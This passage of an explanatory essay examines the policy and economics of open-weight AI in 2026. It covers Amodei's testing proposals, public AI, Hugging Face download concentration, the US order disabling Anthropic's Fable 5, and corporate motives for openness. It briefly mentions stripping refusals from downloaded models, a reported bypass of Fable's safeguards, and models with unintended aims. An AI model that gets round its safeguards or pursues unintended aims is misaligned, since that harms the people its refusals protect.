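He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones here, because developers lose control of them on release. But he argues that banning American businesses from using these models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

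He asks for three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other ways around the rules.
- It should act against "industrial-scale distillation", which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

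Amodei agrees with much of the companies' letter. He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests to settle such questions. He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that may make open models safer.

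In his statement, Amodei would have testers find out whether publishing a model adds risk and whether the developer can reduce it, whereas an opponent of openness would count publication against the model from the start. He also speaks favourably of industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities.

His other two measures, chip controls and action against distillation, would probably affect openness even though they do not target it, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Amodei says distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. If both measures worked as he hopes, the best open models would fall further behind unless American developers published better ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, critics also argue that chip controls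 mainly help China's own chip industry grow, and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique.

### Could an equal test still keep open models out?

Suppose two developers submit models for testing that are equally good at planning a cyberattack. The closed developer has trained its model to refuse such requests, and it monitors accounts for people who get around the refusals. Testers might pass that model because of these protections. The open developer's model also refuses, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals. Seger and colleagues say testers should account for this and for anything dangerous that people could add by retraining. The open model might therefore fail even though it is no more capable than the closed one. If every capable open model failed for this reason, holding open and closed models to the same test would lead to something close to the ban that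 Amodei rejects.

He could reply that the test would then have found a real difference in risk. That reply would be good if testers had measured how much harm publication would add, but weaker if they had ignored similar models that attackers already have, or had trusted a closed developer's monitoring without checking it. In his statement, he does not say how capable a model must be to need testing, or what should happen if it fails. Whether his policy leaves room for strong open models may depend on these details.

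Cost and delay could also keep open models out. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the notoriously slow American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because it has reason to fear them too.

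Sacks and other critics also warn of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, whatever Anthropic's motives are. Mishcon de Reya thinks a rich developer could absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It thinks the right answer is to exempt models below a certain level of capability, provided that AI companies don't set the level by themselves. But a small team would lose the exemption as soon as it built a model that rivalled those of the big companies.

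### Weights without the rest

Even if every open model were safe, publication might do little to spread power. In 2026, employees of leading AI companies started a letter calling for an international effort to slow down the most advanced research, and more than 1,300 people signed it. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares this letter with the one supporting open weights. Scott thinks open weights would embed AI more deeply in the economy, while a managed slowdown could make the leading companies indispensable to the people writing the rules.

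Widder and colleagues had made a more detailed argument about corporate power three years earlier. They examined who controlled each resource needed to build and run a large AI system. A few companies owned most of the computing power. Free collections of web text existed, but turning them into good training data took skilled work and a lot of paid labour. They concluded that openness is necessary for a fair contest in AI but cannot produce one alone. They described most products that small firms make by retraining someone else's model as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The small firms still rent the large companies' machines and inherit those companies' decisions about what the model learned.

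Widder and colleagues also argue that releasing software for free can strengthen the company that releases it. Meta developed PyTorch, a free toolkit that most academic AI researchers use. Anyone may change it, but because so many people build with it, Meta can easily adopt their ideas and hire people who already know its tools. Google's equivalent, TensorFlow, works especially well with chips that Google rents out.

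Openness also doesn't ensure that anyone checks for faults. OpenSSL, a free program, once protected about two-thirds of the world's websites while receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Anyone could read its code, but a serious flaw called Heartbleed went unnoticed, partly because nobody was paying for a thorough inspection. The same could happen with a popular open model, which would be much harder to inspect.

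Their paper dates from 2023, when Meta was the most prominent company publishing weights. Chinese companies have since taken the lead, but a hospital has no more influence over them than it had over Meta.

### The case for public AI

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) update this argument in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They call open weights "inert" until somebody provides the machines, engineers and software to make them useful. They compare the result to a free library that has grown so large that readers need to hire a private guide to find a book, so in practice only people who can pay for a guide can read the books.

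Publishing a model also doesn't give other developers the feedback from its users. When doctors correct a draft letter, their corrections show where the model went wrong. A closed provider can learn from many customers at once, if its contracts allow this. When the hospital runs its own copy of an open model, the corrections stay in the hospital. This protects patients, but the developers of the next open model never see the corrections. Tan and colleagues point out that closed companies learn even from volunteers who write open-source software, because many of these volunteers use closed coding agents and routinely correct the agents' work.

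Tan and colleagues want open models to be part of public AI, meaning models and computing infrastructure that institutions answerable to the public fund, host and govern. They set out four principles:

- **Public support:** public money and infrastructure should cover data, retraining and the running of models, as well as the original training.
- **Public access:** everyone should be able to build, adapt and use competitive models, including poorly funded researchers and local communities.
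- **Public accountability:** governments, national laboratories, public utilities, universities and non-profits should provide, host and maintain the models and the infrastructure around them.
- **Private commitments:** governments should encourage or require companies to make commitments about openness, safety and community control.

Some of this exists on a small scale. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility uses computing power donated from several countries to offer free access to models such as the Swiss model Apertus. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study the inner workings of open models on shared machines. The German non-profit LAION used public supercomputers to train models that connect language with sound and images. One of them had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as a popular version of Meta's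 Llama. This suggests public support can produce widely used tools, though LAION's are specialised and much cheaper to train than a leading language model.

Tan and colleagues don't think that cheap or free AI from companies makes any of this unnecessary, because access doesn't give users a say in how a company behaves. When Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, for example, users could do nothing about it. Tan and colleagues also consider regulation necessary but insufficient, since forbidding companies to do harm doesn't provide universities with chips.

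### Remedies that pull in different directions

People who worry about responsibility want someone to check a dangerous model before release and keep control of it afterwards, while those who worry about power want more institutions to have the means to build and run models. A remedy for one worry can leave the other unresolved. For example, a harmless model could pass every test and still be useless to a school without the computers to run it. A university could also train a model on a public supercomputer, publish it for the common good and help someone make a virus.

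The remedies can also undermine each other. Expensive tests would leave fewer organisations able to release a capable model, which would increase concentration. Public money for open models would make them more capable, so a dangerous one could do more harm.

Some institutions could serve both purposes. A public host could run a capable model, give schools and hospitals cheap access, watch for attacks and let researchers examine the model under supervision. It could publish the weights of models that pass the tests and keep the rest on its own machines. Seger and colleagues' independent body for deciding who gets access would fit well into this arrangement. But anyone using an unpublished model would have to trust the host, much as they now have to trust a company.

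### When the public host is the problem

Public bodies can abuse that trust. An elected government issued the order that shut foreigners out of Fable 5, and a public host might find such an order harder to resist because the same government would be paying for its machines. The host could also keep records of what people ask, and a future government might want to read them.

Neglect may be the more common failure. Tan and colleagues concede that public technology projects have a long history of inefficiency and mismanagement, and that special interests can capture them. They point to successes such as the internet, the Hubble Space Telescope and GPS. GPS is an awkward example, because the American military ran it and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a better one, because no single country controls it. Tan and colleagues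 like the idea of an "Airbus for AI" run jointly by several countries, which would make it harder for one government to misuse the models but would probably also slow decisions.

The results so far are modest. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of chip time on public supercomputers, but Tan and colleagues describe its models as still unremarkable next to those of the leading open developers. Public money may also end up with the companies it was meant to counterbalance. Widder and colleagues found in 2023 that publicly funded computing programmes usually rented their machines from the big cloud companies.

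Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, would rather give control to communities than to states or companies. Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, with the community's consent, and used open-source tools to train a Māori language model on its own machines. The community also wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to real control over AI, but a model for one language is a far smaller project than a general model that can compete with Anthropic's or Moonshot AI's.

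Published weights offer some protection against a bad public host. If the host starts spying on users or loses its funding, a hospital can move the same model to another host or to its own machines. This is a good reason to combine public AI with openness. The AI Now Institute, where West works, calls meaningful openness a key component of AI in the public interest. But this protection does not extend to models that are too dangerous to publish. Their users would depend on a gatekeeper, and on whether courts, auditors and voters could keep it honest.

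## Whether open models spread power

Supporters expect open release to give many people control over AI, while critics expect the companies that train the models to remain dominant. Download records provide evidence on part of each prediction, since they show whose models people choose and how quickly a leading company can lose its lead.

### Counting 2.2 billion downloads

Hugging Face is the main place where developers publish open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which benefits when open models succeed, but some of their findings are awkward for advocates of openness.

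Raw download counts are misleading because software does much of the downloading. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small old model called OPT-125M during testing, though hardly anyone uses it for anything else. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads.

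For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, arguing that by then automatic downloads far outnumber real ones. This seems sensible, although it leaves out real users of older models, such as a hospital that is happy with the one it has.

Longpre and colleagues also had to decide who gets credit for a derivative model. If a volunteer compresses Alibaba's Qwen so that it runs on a laptop, downloads of the compressed version could count for the volunteer or for Alibaba. They credit the publisher in some analyses and the original developer in others, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

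Even after cleaning the data, Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies for real usage". A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. The records also leave out closed models, which had about 80% of usage and 95% of revenue according to research they cite. A company's share of downloads therefore covers only open models, the smaller part of the market.

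### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's market share and add up the results. Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of downloads:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

A monopoly scores 1, and a market split equally among four developers scores 0.25. If the largest developer in the example bought the second largest, the index would rise to 0.54. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the largest developers, so ten developers with 1% each add only 0.001 together.

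The index also depends on who gets credit for the downloads. Suppose ten volunteer groups each publish a compressed copy of the same Alibaba model, and each gets a tenth of all downloads. If the volunteers get the credit, the index is 0.10, which measures concentration among those who package the models. If Alibaba gets the credit, the index is 1, which measures concentration among those who decided what the models learned.

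### Concentration fell, then rose again

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. All American developers combined had more than 60%, and that share alone adds at least 0.36 to the index for countries. Most of the popular models were small, and they sorted or searched text and images instead of producing them.

The change began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Thousands of hobbyists retrained it to draw in particular styles and published the results, often as small add-on files. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%, and the index fell steeply, especially in early 2024. This is good evidence that open release can spread the ability to make things with AI, at least when retraining is cheap and people enjoy doing it.

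The big companies' falling share of open downloads is weaker evidence that they lost power. OpenAI, for instance, sold access to its best models during these years instead of publishing them. A company that does this can lose its share of open downloads while becoming much more important.

In 2025 concentration began to rise again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Chinese developers as a whole had 17.1% and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had led. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the field moves in cycles, in which a new technology opens it up and the leaders of the next wave then consolidate it. They may be right, but one fall and the start of one rise are limited evidence of a cycle.

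The comparison between China and the United States covers only about a third of downloads in that last year, because more than half went to models from online groups or from individuals with no stated affiliation. Other ways of counting give China a much bigger lead. A table from the same project, reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, puts China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. Hugging Face (2026) put China at 41% for the past year. China is ahead in all these counts, but the margin varies so much that none of the exact percentages is very reliable.

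### A leader that can be replaced

The most detailed update, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), covers only language models, tracking about 1,500 of the main ones. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads. Developers built 69% of new derivative models on Qwen in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

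These figures look like the concentration that critics expected, but the lead has passed from France to the United States to China in less than three years, and the earlier leaders looked just as secure. Models from the French company Mistral were the basis for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share reached 44% the following August and has since dropped to 11%.

Figures from OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models, show even faster changes. In June 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models handled up to 75.6% of the text that the leading open models processed there. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share was 31.1%. The phone maker Xiaomi had gone from zero to 27.2% within about a month of releasing a new model. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter's figures because its users and its selection of models are unusual. The service is also designed for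 switching between models, so it naturally attracts people who do so.

Still, a leader has less power over customers who can leave within weeks than over customers who are stuck. A hospital using Qwen can keep its current copy and choose another developer's model next time, though it would have to repeat any retraining. It has fewer real choices than there are published models, because nearly all the serious alternatives come from companies that can afford large training runs.

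### One percent of models, 99 percent of downloads

Critics often cite *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024), which examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face in October 2023 and found that 1% of them accounted for 99% of downloads. Another 71% had no downloads. Newer Hugging Face data show little change, with 1.5% of 2.96 million models accounting for 99.2% of downloads, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

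One percent of 348,181 is still about 3,500 models, so this is a less extreme concentration of power than it sounds. If 3,500 models shared those downloads equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for models would be below 0.0003, which is close to perfect competition. For the same data, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one participant has everything, would be at least 0.98. It is so high because it includes all the abandoned experiments, class exercises and duplicates that nobody wanted. The people who made those models have not lost power to anyone. Osborne and colleagues also point out that activity in ordinary open-source software is similarly uneven.

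Narrower figures are more worrying. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Among 4,121 models that people had retrained, 52 were the basis for 80% of the retrained versions. Osborne and colleagues measured a model's popularity by how many demonstration apps on Hugging Face used it, and found that six organisations, led by Meta and Google, had made about a third of the top 100 models.

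### Many publishers, few starting points

Training a capable model from scratch is very expensive, while retraining or compressing one is cheap, so there can be millions of models but few important ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) shows this pattern by arranging 1.86 million models into family trees.

One family tree of models starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 146 descendants. Eighteen come directly from IBM's model, five of them retrained and thirteen compressed. Other people then adapted some of those, and so on for five generations. These developers chose what their versions should be good at and what machines should run them, but they all built on IBM's original training, so they are less independent than they look in a list of models.

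People can retrain a model to undo some of what it has learned, if they know it is there. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, and argues that when the original developers publish neither data nor code, their decisions become everyone's defaults. For example, a hospital might choose carefully among twenty medical models without realising that eighteen of them are versions of Qwen with the same gaps.

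Most of this activity also involves fairly modest AI. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. So a minority of users moved to very large models, while the typical download would still run on a laptop. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model detected explicit images.

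Such tools are useful, and it is good that nobody can take them away. But the worry that a few companies will control the economy or the armed forces is about much larger models. The Chinese companies that publish the most capable open models have little to offer people with small machines. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai release almost nothing below 70 billion weights, according to news.baeke.info.

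### The new middlemen

As models grew, new publishers appeared between the developers and the users. They mostly repackage other people's models, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Three of these publishers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the last year that Longpre and colleagues studied. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek.

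Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers. Both make models practical to use, and intermediaries influence which models ordinary users try, because many people will take whatever version is ready to run. But a cloud provider owns machines that its customers cannot easily replace, whereas anyone who dislikes an intermediary's version of an open model can compress the original themselves. Intermediaries therefore have little power over users, unless users stop checking what they download.

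### Fewer developers disclose their data

More people were publishing models, but users were learning less about how those models were made. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Models whose developers disclosed their training data and made it available fell from 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 to about 39% in 2025, while those with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Longpre and colleagues count 2025 as the first year in which people downloaded more open-weight models without disclosed data than fully open-source ones.

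This partly reflects a change in what people download. Many early models were research tools that classified text, and their developers had little reason to hide the data. Later models were commercial products. The decline leaves more power with the original developers, because outsiders who cannot rebuild a model have to wait for the next release if a problem lies deep in its training.

### When Washington cut off Fable 5

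Download shares are a poor measure of continued access, which many supporters of open models care about most. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, an unusually clear example of why continued access matters.

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Lutnick raised the fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). A way around Fable's safeguards had apparently prompted the order. Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

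The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department had regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never to deny a product to every foreigner. Some organisations got Mythos 5 back on 27 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to MeriTalk.

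The order did not affect people running downloaded models, who could keep using them, retrain them, and download others. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and announced that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai had obvious commercial reasons to say so, and its shares rose by more than 30%.

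Former Fable users who switched to an open model had to accept a weaker one. DeepSeek's V4, for example, performed about as well as American models from February and March. According to Gordon, a million tokens (words or word fragments) of output cost $3.48 from V4 Pro and $50 from Fable. The lower price might have made up for the weaker performance in drafting discharge letters, but not in security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of security flaws.

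Most customers could probably also make do with another closed model for a few weeks. But open models offered an assurance that the next order could not take away the fallback too. Some businesses evidently value this. Fortune (2026) reports that many more American companies began talking about open models after the suspension, and that customers now want an alternative for anything essential.

Tech Policy Press argues that nobody could switch off open models in the same way, because many run on laptops and most of the strongest come from companies largely outside the US government's reach. This is true of a model on the hospital's own machine. But most people who use the largest open models have to rent machines, and a government can order the machines' owners to stop running a model. Users could then move the same model to a host in another country, which is much better than losing it,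 though privacy law might prevent a hospital from sending patient records there.

### Could open weights slow AI down?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks open weights decentralise power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks they could centralise it. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

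Ball later explained that open models help AI reach people about as quickly as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models by discouraging investment, according to cloudmagazin (2026). Suppose a company spends $3 billion training a model and then earns $1 billion a month from it, after running costs, until somebody publishes an equally good one. The company makes a profit of $1 billion if that takes four months, but loses $1 billion if it takes two, in which case investors may refuse to pay for the next model. Ball fears that only governments would then be left to pay.

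Income usually continues after a free equivalent appears, but the example assumes it stops at once. Customers may stay because they trust the company, like its other products or don't want the trouble of switching. The research that Longpre and colleagues cite found that closed models took 95% of revenue in 2025, even though open ones cost about a sixth as much to run. Kimi K3 has since come much closer to the best closed models than most earlier open releases had. If such models keep arriving within two or three months of the closed ones, they will be a better test of Ball's argument.

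Ball works for OpenAI, which sells closed models. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but not to dismiss it. OpenAI also signed the July letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Ball sounded more hopeful about open models in an earlier conversation with Interconnects AI, where he guessed that growing government control over AI companies would be "probably profoundly good" for open-weight AI in the long run. The two views are compatible, because government pressure could push customers towards open models, and their success could then discourage investment.

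Slower progress would not necessarily concentrate power. If the leading company cannot pull far ahead, its competitors have more time to catch up, and people who fear a runaway leader might welcome that. Ball's stronger point is about who would pay for training. If private investors stopped funding it and one government took over, everybody could have a copy of the latest model while a single authority decided what the next one would be like. Barak could therefore be right about existing models even if Ball is right about future ones. Ball's concern would not apply in the same way if several governments funded competing models, or if the funder were an accountable body of the kind that supporters of public AI want.

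### Which power moves and which stays

Open release takes away a developer's power to withdraw a model and much of its power to set the price of using one. It also lets more people adapt AI, as hobbyists did with Stable Diffusion.

The power to create the next leading model stays with those who can pay to train it, although the leading open developer seems to change more often than critics expected. The original developers also keep most of the knowledge of what went into their models, and releasing a model does not distribute chips more widely.

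Kimi K3 illustrates how open models can spread power and how the need for chips limits this. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other companies could prepare to serve those customers because Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. If the model had been closed, the customers could only have waited. But serving the model took large numbers of specialised chips, and Nvidia still dominates the market for them, as daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* points out. Would-be customers therefore still depended on the few companies with enough machines to run it.

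## Whose interests open AI serves

Companies that sell chips and rent out computers gain from free models, because people need computers to run them. Others support open release for different reasons, some commercial and some generous. Those reasons help predict who will keep publishing weights and when they might stop.

### A free model helps whoever sells the rest

Economists call products that people use together complements, and the seller of one usually gains when the other gets cheaper. Suppose a hospital will pay up to $100,000 a year to have its discharge letters drafted. If the developer of a closed model charges $70,000, everyone else involved has to share the remaining $30,000. If the model is free, the owner of the machines, the firm that connects the model to the hospital's records and the firm that keeps it secure can compete for the whole $100,000, and the hospital may keep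 some of it.

Nvidia's gain from open models is less obvious, since closed models also run on its chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, expects capable free models to bring it more customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, both large customers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, which smaller customers such as hospitals can't do. But Nvidia is hardly committed to openness itself. Within days of signing the July letter in support of open weights, it invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up that Forlini describes as a long-term customer.

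A company with the second-best model has another reason to publish it. The company could not charge much for the model anyway, and a free alternative limits what the leader can charge.

### Twenty-five signatories

The letter on Microsoft's website had more than 270 signatories by 3 August 2026. The 25 on the original version make a convenient sample.

| What they mainly do | Signatories | What in the letter suits them |
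|---|---|---|
| Sell chips, servers or cloud computing | Dell, Microsoft, Nvidia | Wider use of AI, more access to compute |
| Develop models and publish at least some weights | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | No early restrictions, a defence of distillation |
| Sell software or services that can use other developers' models | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Lower prices, freedom to change supplier |
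| Host or compare models | Arena, Hugging Face | Many models from many developers |
| Invest in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Start-ups can build products without training a model |
| Campaign or maintain shared software | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Openness is part of their mission, or helps their members |
| Produce minerals | Mariana Minerals | Cheaper AI, like any other customer |

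At least 21 of the 25 signatories have a fairly direct commercial interest in what they signed. This makes them better witnesses for some of the letter's claims. Replit, which sells a coding service built on other companies' models, knows what those models cost. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". The commercial interest of companies that buy AI is itself evidence for their claim that open models save them money and make it easier to switch supplier.

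The claim that open weights make AI safer, however, needs evidence from someone other than the signatories. They would gain if policymakers in Washington believed it, whether or not it was true, and a misused model would mostly harm other people.

Reports of a possible crackdown on Chinese models prompted the letter, but it mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. In it, the signatories ask for government help, but none of them promises to publish anything.

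That may have made it easier for OpenAI and Google to sign. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* had named them and Anthropic as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI and Google still signed that weekend. Developers of closed models can have a selfish reason to defend open ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, feared a government that decides which models companies may offer.

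### Would Anthropic's rules help Anthropic?

The same test applies to Anthropic, which did not sign. Amodei asked for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory testing. All three could help Anthropic's business even if they did nothing for safety. Chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would make its models harder to imitate. Testing would be a small expense for a company whose annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, according to Fortune.

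David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei replied in August that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

This is a good answer for small start-ups, but they are not the competitors that threaten Anthropic most. Moonshot AI would probably not qualify for an exemption. It could presumably afford the tests, but unlike OpenAI and Google, it could not meet a requirement to monitor how people use its best model. The charge of self-interest is strongest here, and depends on details Amodei has not settled.

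Anthropic has also taken positions that could cost it money. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models while admitting it would protect American AI companies from competition. Axios reports that in Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill requiring independent tests every six months and letting the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. In February the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). These positions don't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, since a reputation for caution may attract customers. But a company that only wanted to keep competitors out would have had little reason to oppose the ban.

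Anthropic's objection to Chinese companies training on its models' answers, a
practice known as distillation, is more awkward because Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Signatories of the July letter have the opposite interest, since many small developers rely on distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls the letter's defence of the technique its one surprising note.

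### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Chinese developers publish their models' weights mainly for commercial reasons. American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022, and publishing the weights lets a company like Moonshot reach customers through other companies' machines. Moonshot earns nothing directly from most of that use, but its model becomes widely known, and the company can still sell subscriptions and access through its own service.

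Chan does not think the chip shortage fully explains the practice. But if it is an important cause, the controls that Amodei wants to tighten give Chinese companies a reason to keep publishing. A company that had enough chips to serve all its customers would have more to lose from letting others host its model.

China gains influence if other countries build on its open models. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI and for preventing a "new historical injustice". This message appeals to countries that fear being left behind, and Chan thinks American companies risk losing ground if those countries build on Chinese models.

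Dean Ball fears that free open models will drive away private investors until only the state is left to pay for training. If he is right, open release would hurt American companies that rely on private investors more than it would hurt a government that was willing to pay anyway. That would give the Chinese government a strategic reason to encourage open release, but it doesn't show that Moonshot had any such plan.

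Chinese developers also have more ordinary motives. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) includes an interview with one at Ant Group, a financial technology company, who guessed that half of the Chinese open-source AI community were PhD students working "with full passion". The developer also said that companies contribute to open projects partly to become famous. The same developer could not apply from mainland China for a licence to use Meta's Llama.

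### Meta's two changes of course

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could publish its models because its business did not depend on keeping them closed (Bender, 2026, *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*). Meta also needed others to use Llama so that a community would grow around it and improve it.

That argument explains why openness suited Meta at the time, but it gives no reason to stay open if Meta began to sell its models, which it soon did. Llama disappointed much of Silicon Valley, and Meta hired a new team to build models it could charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose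 6% on the news. Helped by its advertising income, Meta later sold access to an improved version for less than most rivals charged, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

Meta then partly reversed itself on 10 August, when it announced Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, and published another essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone because people's values conflict, so safety depends on a balance of power in which everybody has access to superintelligence. For example, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win unjust cases, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He adds that the balance will favour individuals if Meta's principles lead the industry.

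PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business that earned Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission matters because Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a Meta agent that knows their goals and helps manage their health and money. He promises a private mode that even Meta cannot look into, but Meta's policies at the time let it train on nearly every conversation people had with its assistant, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). A free agent from Meta would give people access to AI without giving them control over it.

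On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, about six months after the closed Muse Spark. The licence lets individuals and small firms use the model freely. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit. Meta's newest model, Muse Wonder, remains closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

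Security may be part of the explanation, but it cannot explain the revenue limit, because a company's income has little to do with how dangerous its copy of a model is. The limit does stop large hosting companies from undercutting Meta. Meta's record is consistent with a company publishing what it does not need to charge for. It also suggests that a company that abandons open releases can return to them, though later and with more conditions. One company's history can't show how common this is.

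### What 17 developers said

Commercial motives look less dominant outside the largest companies. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects run by organisations including start-ups, research institutes, volunteer groups and Meta. They found social, economic and technical motives, often in the same project.

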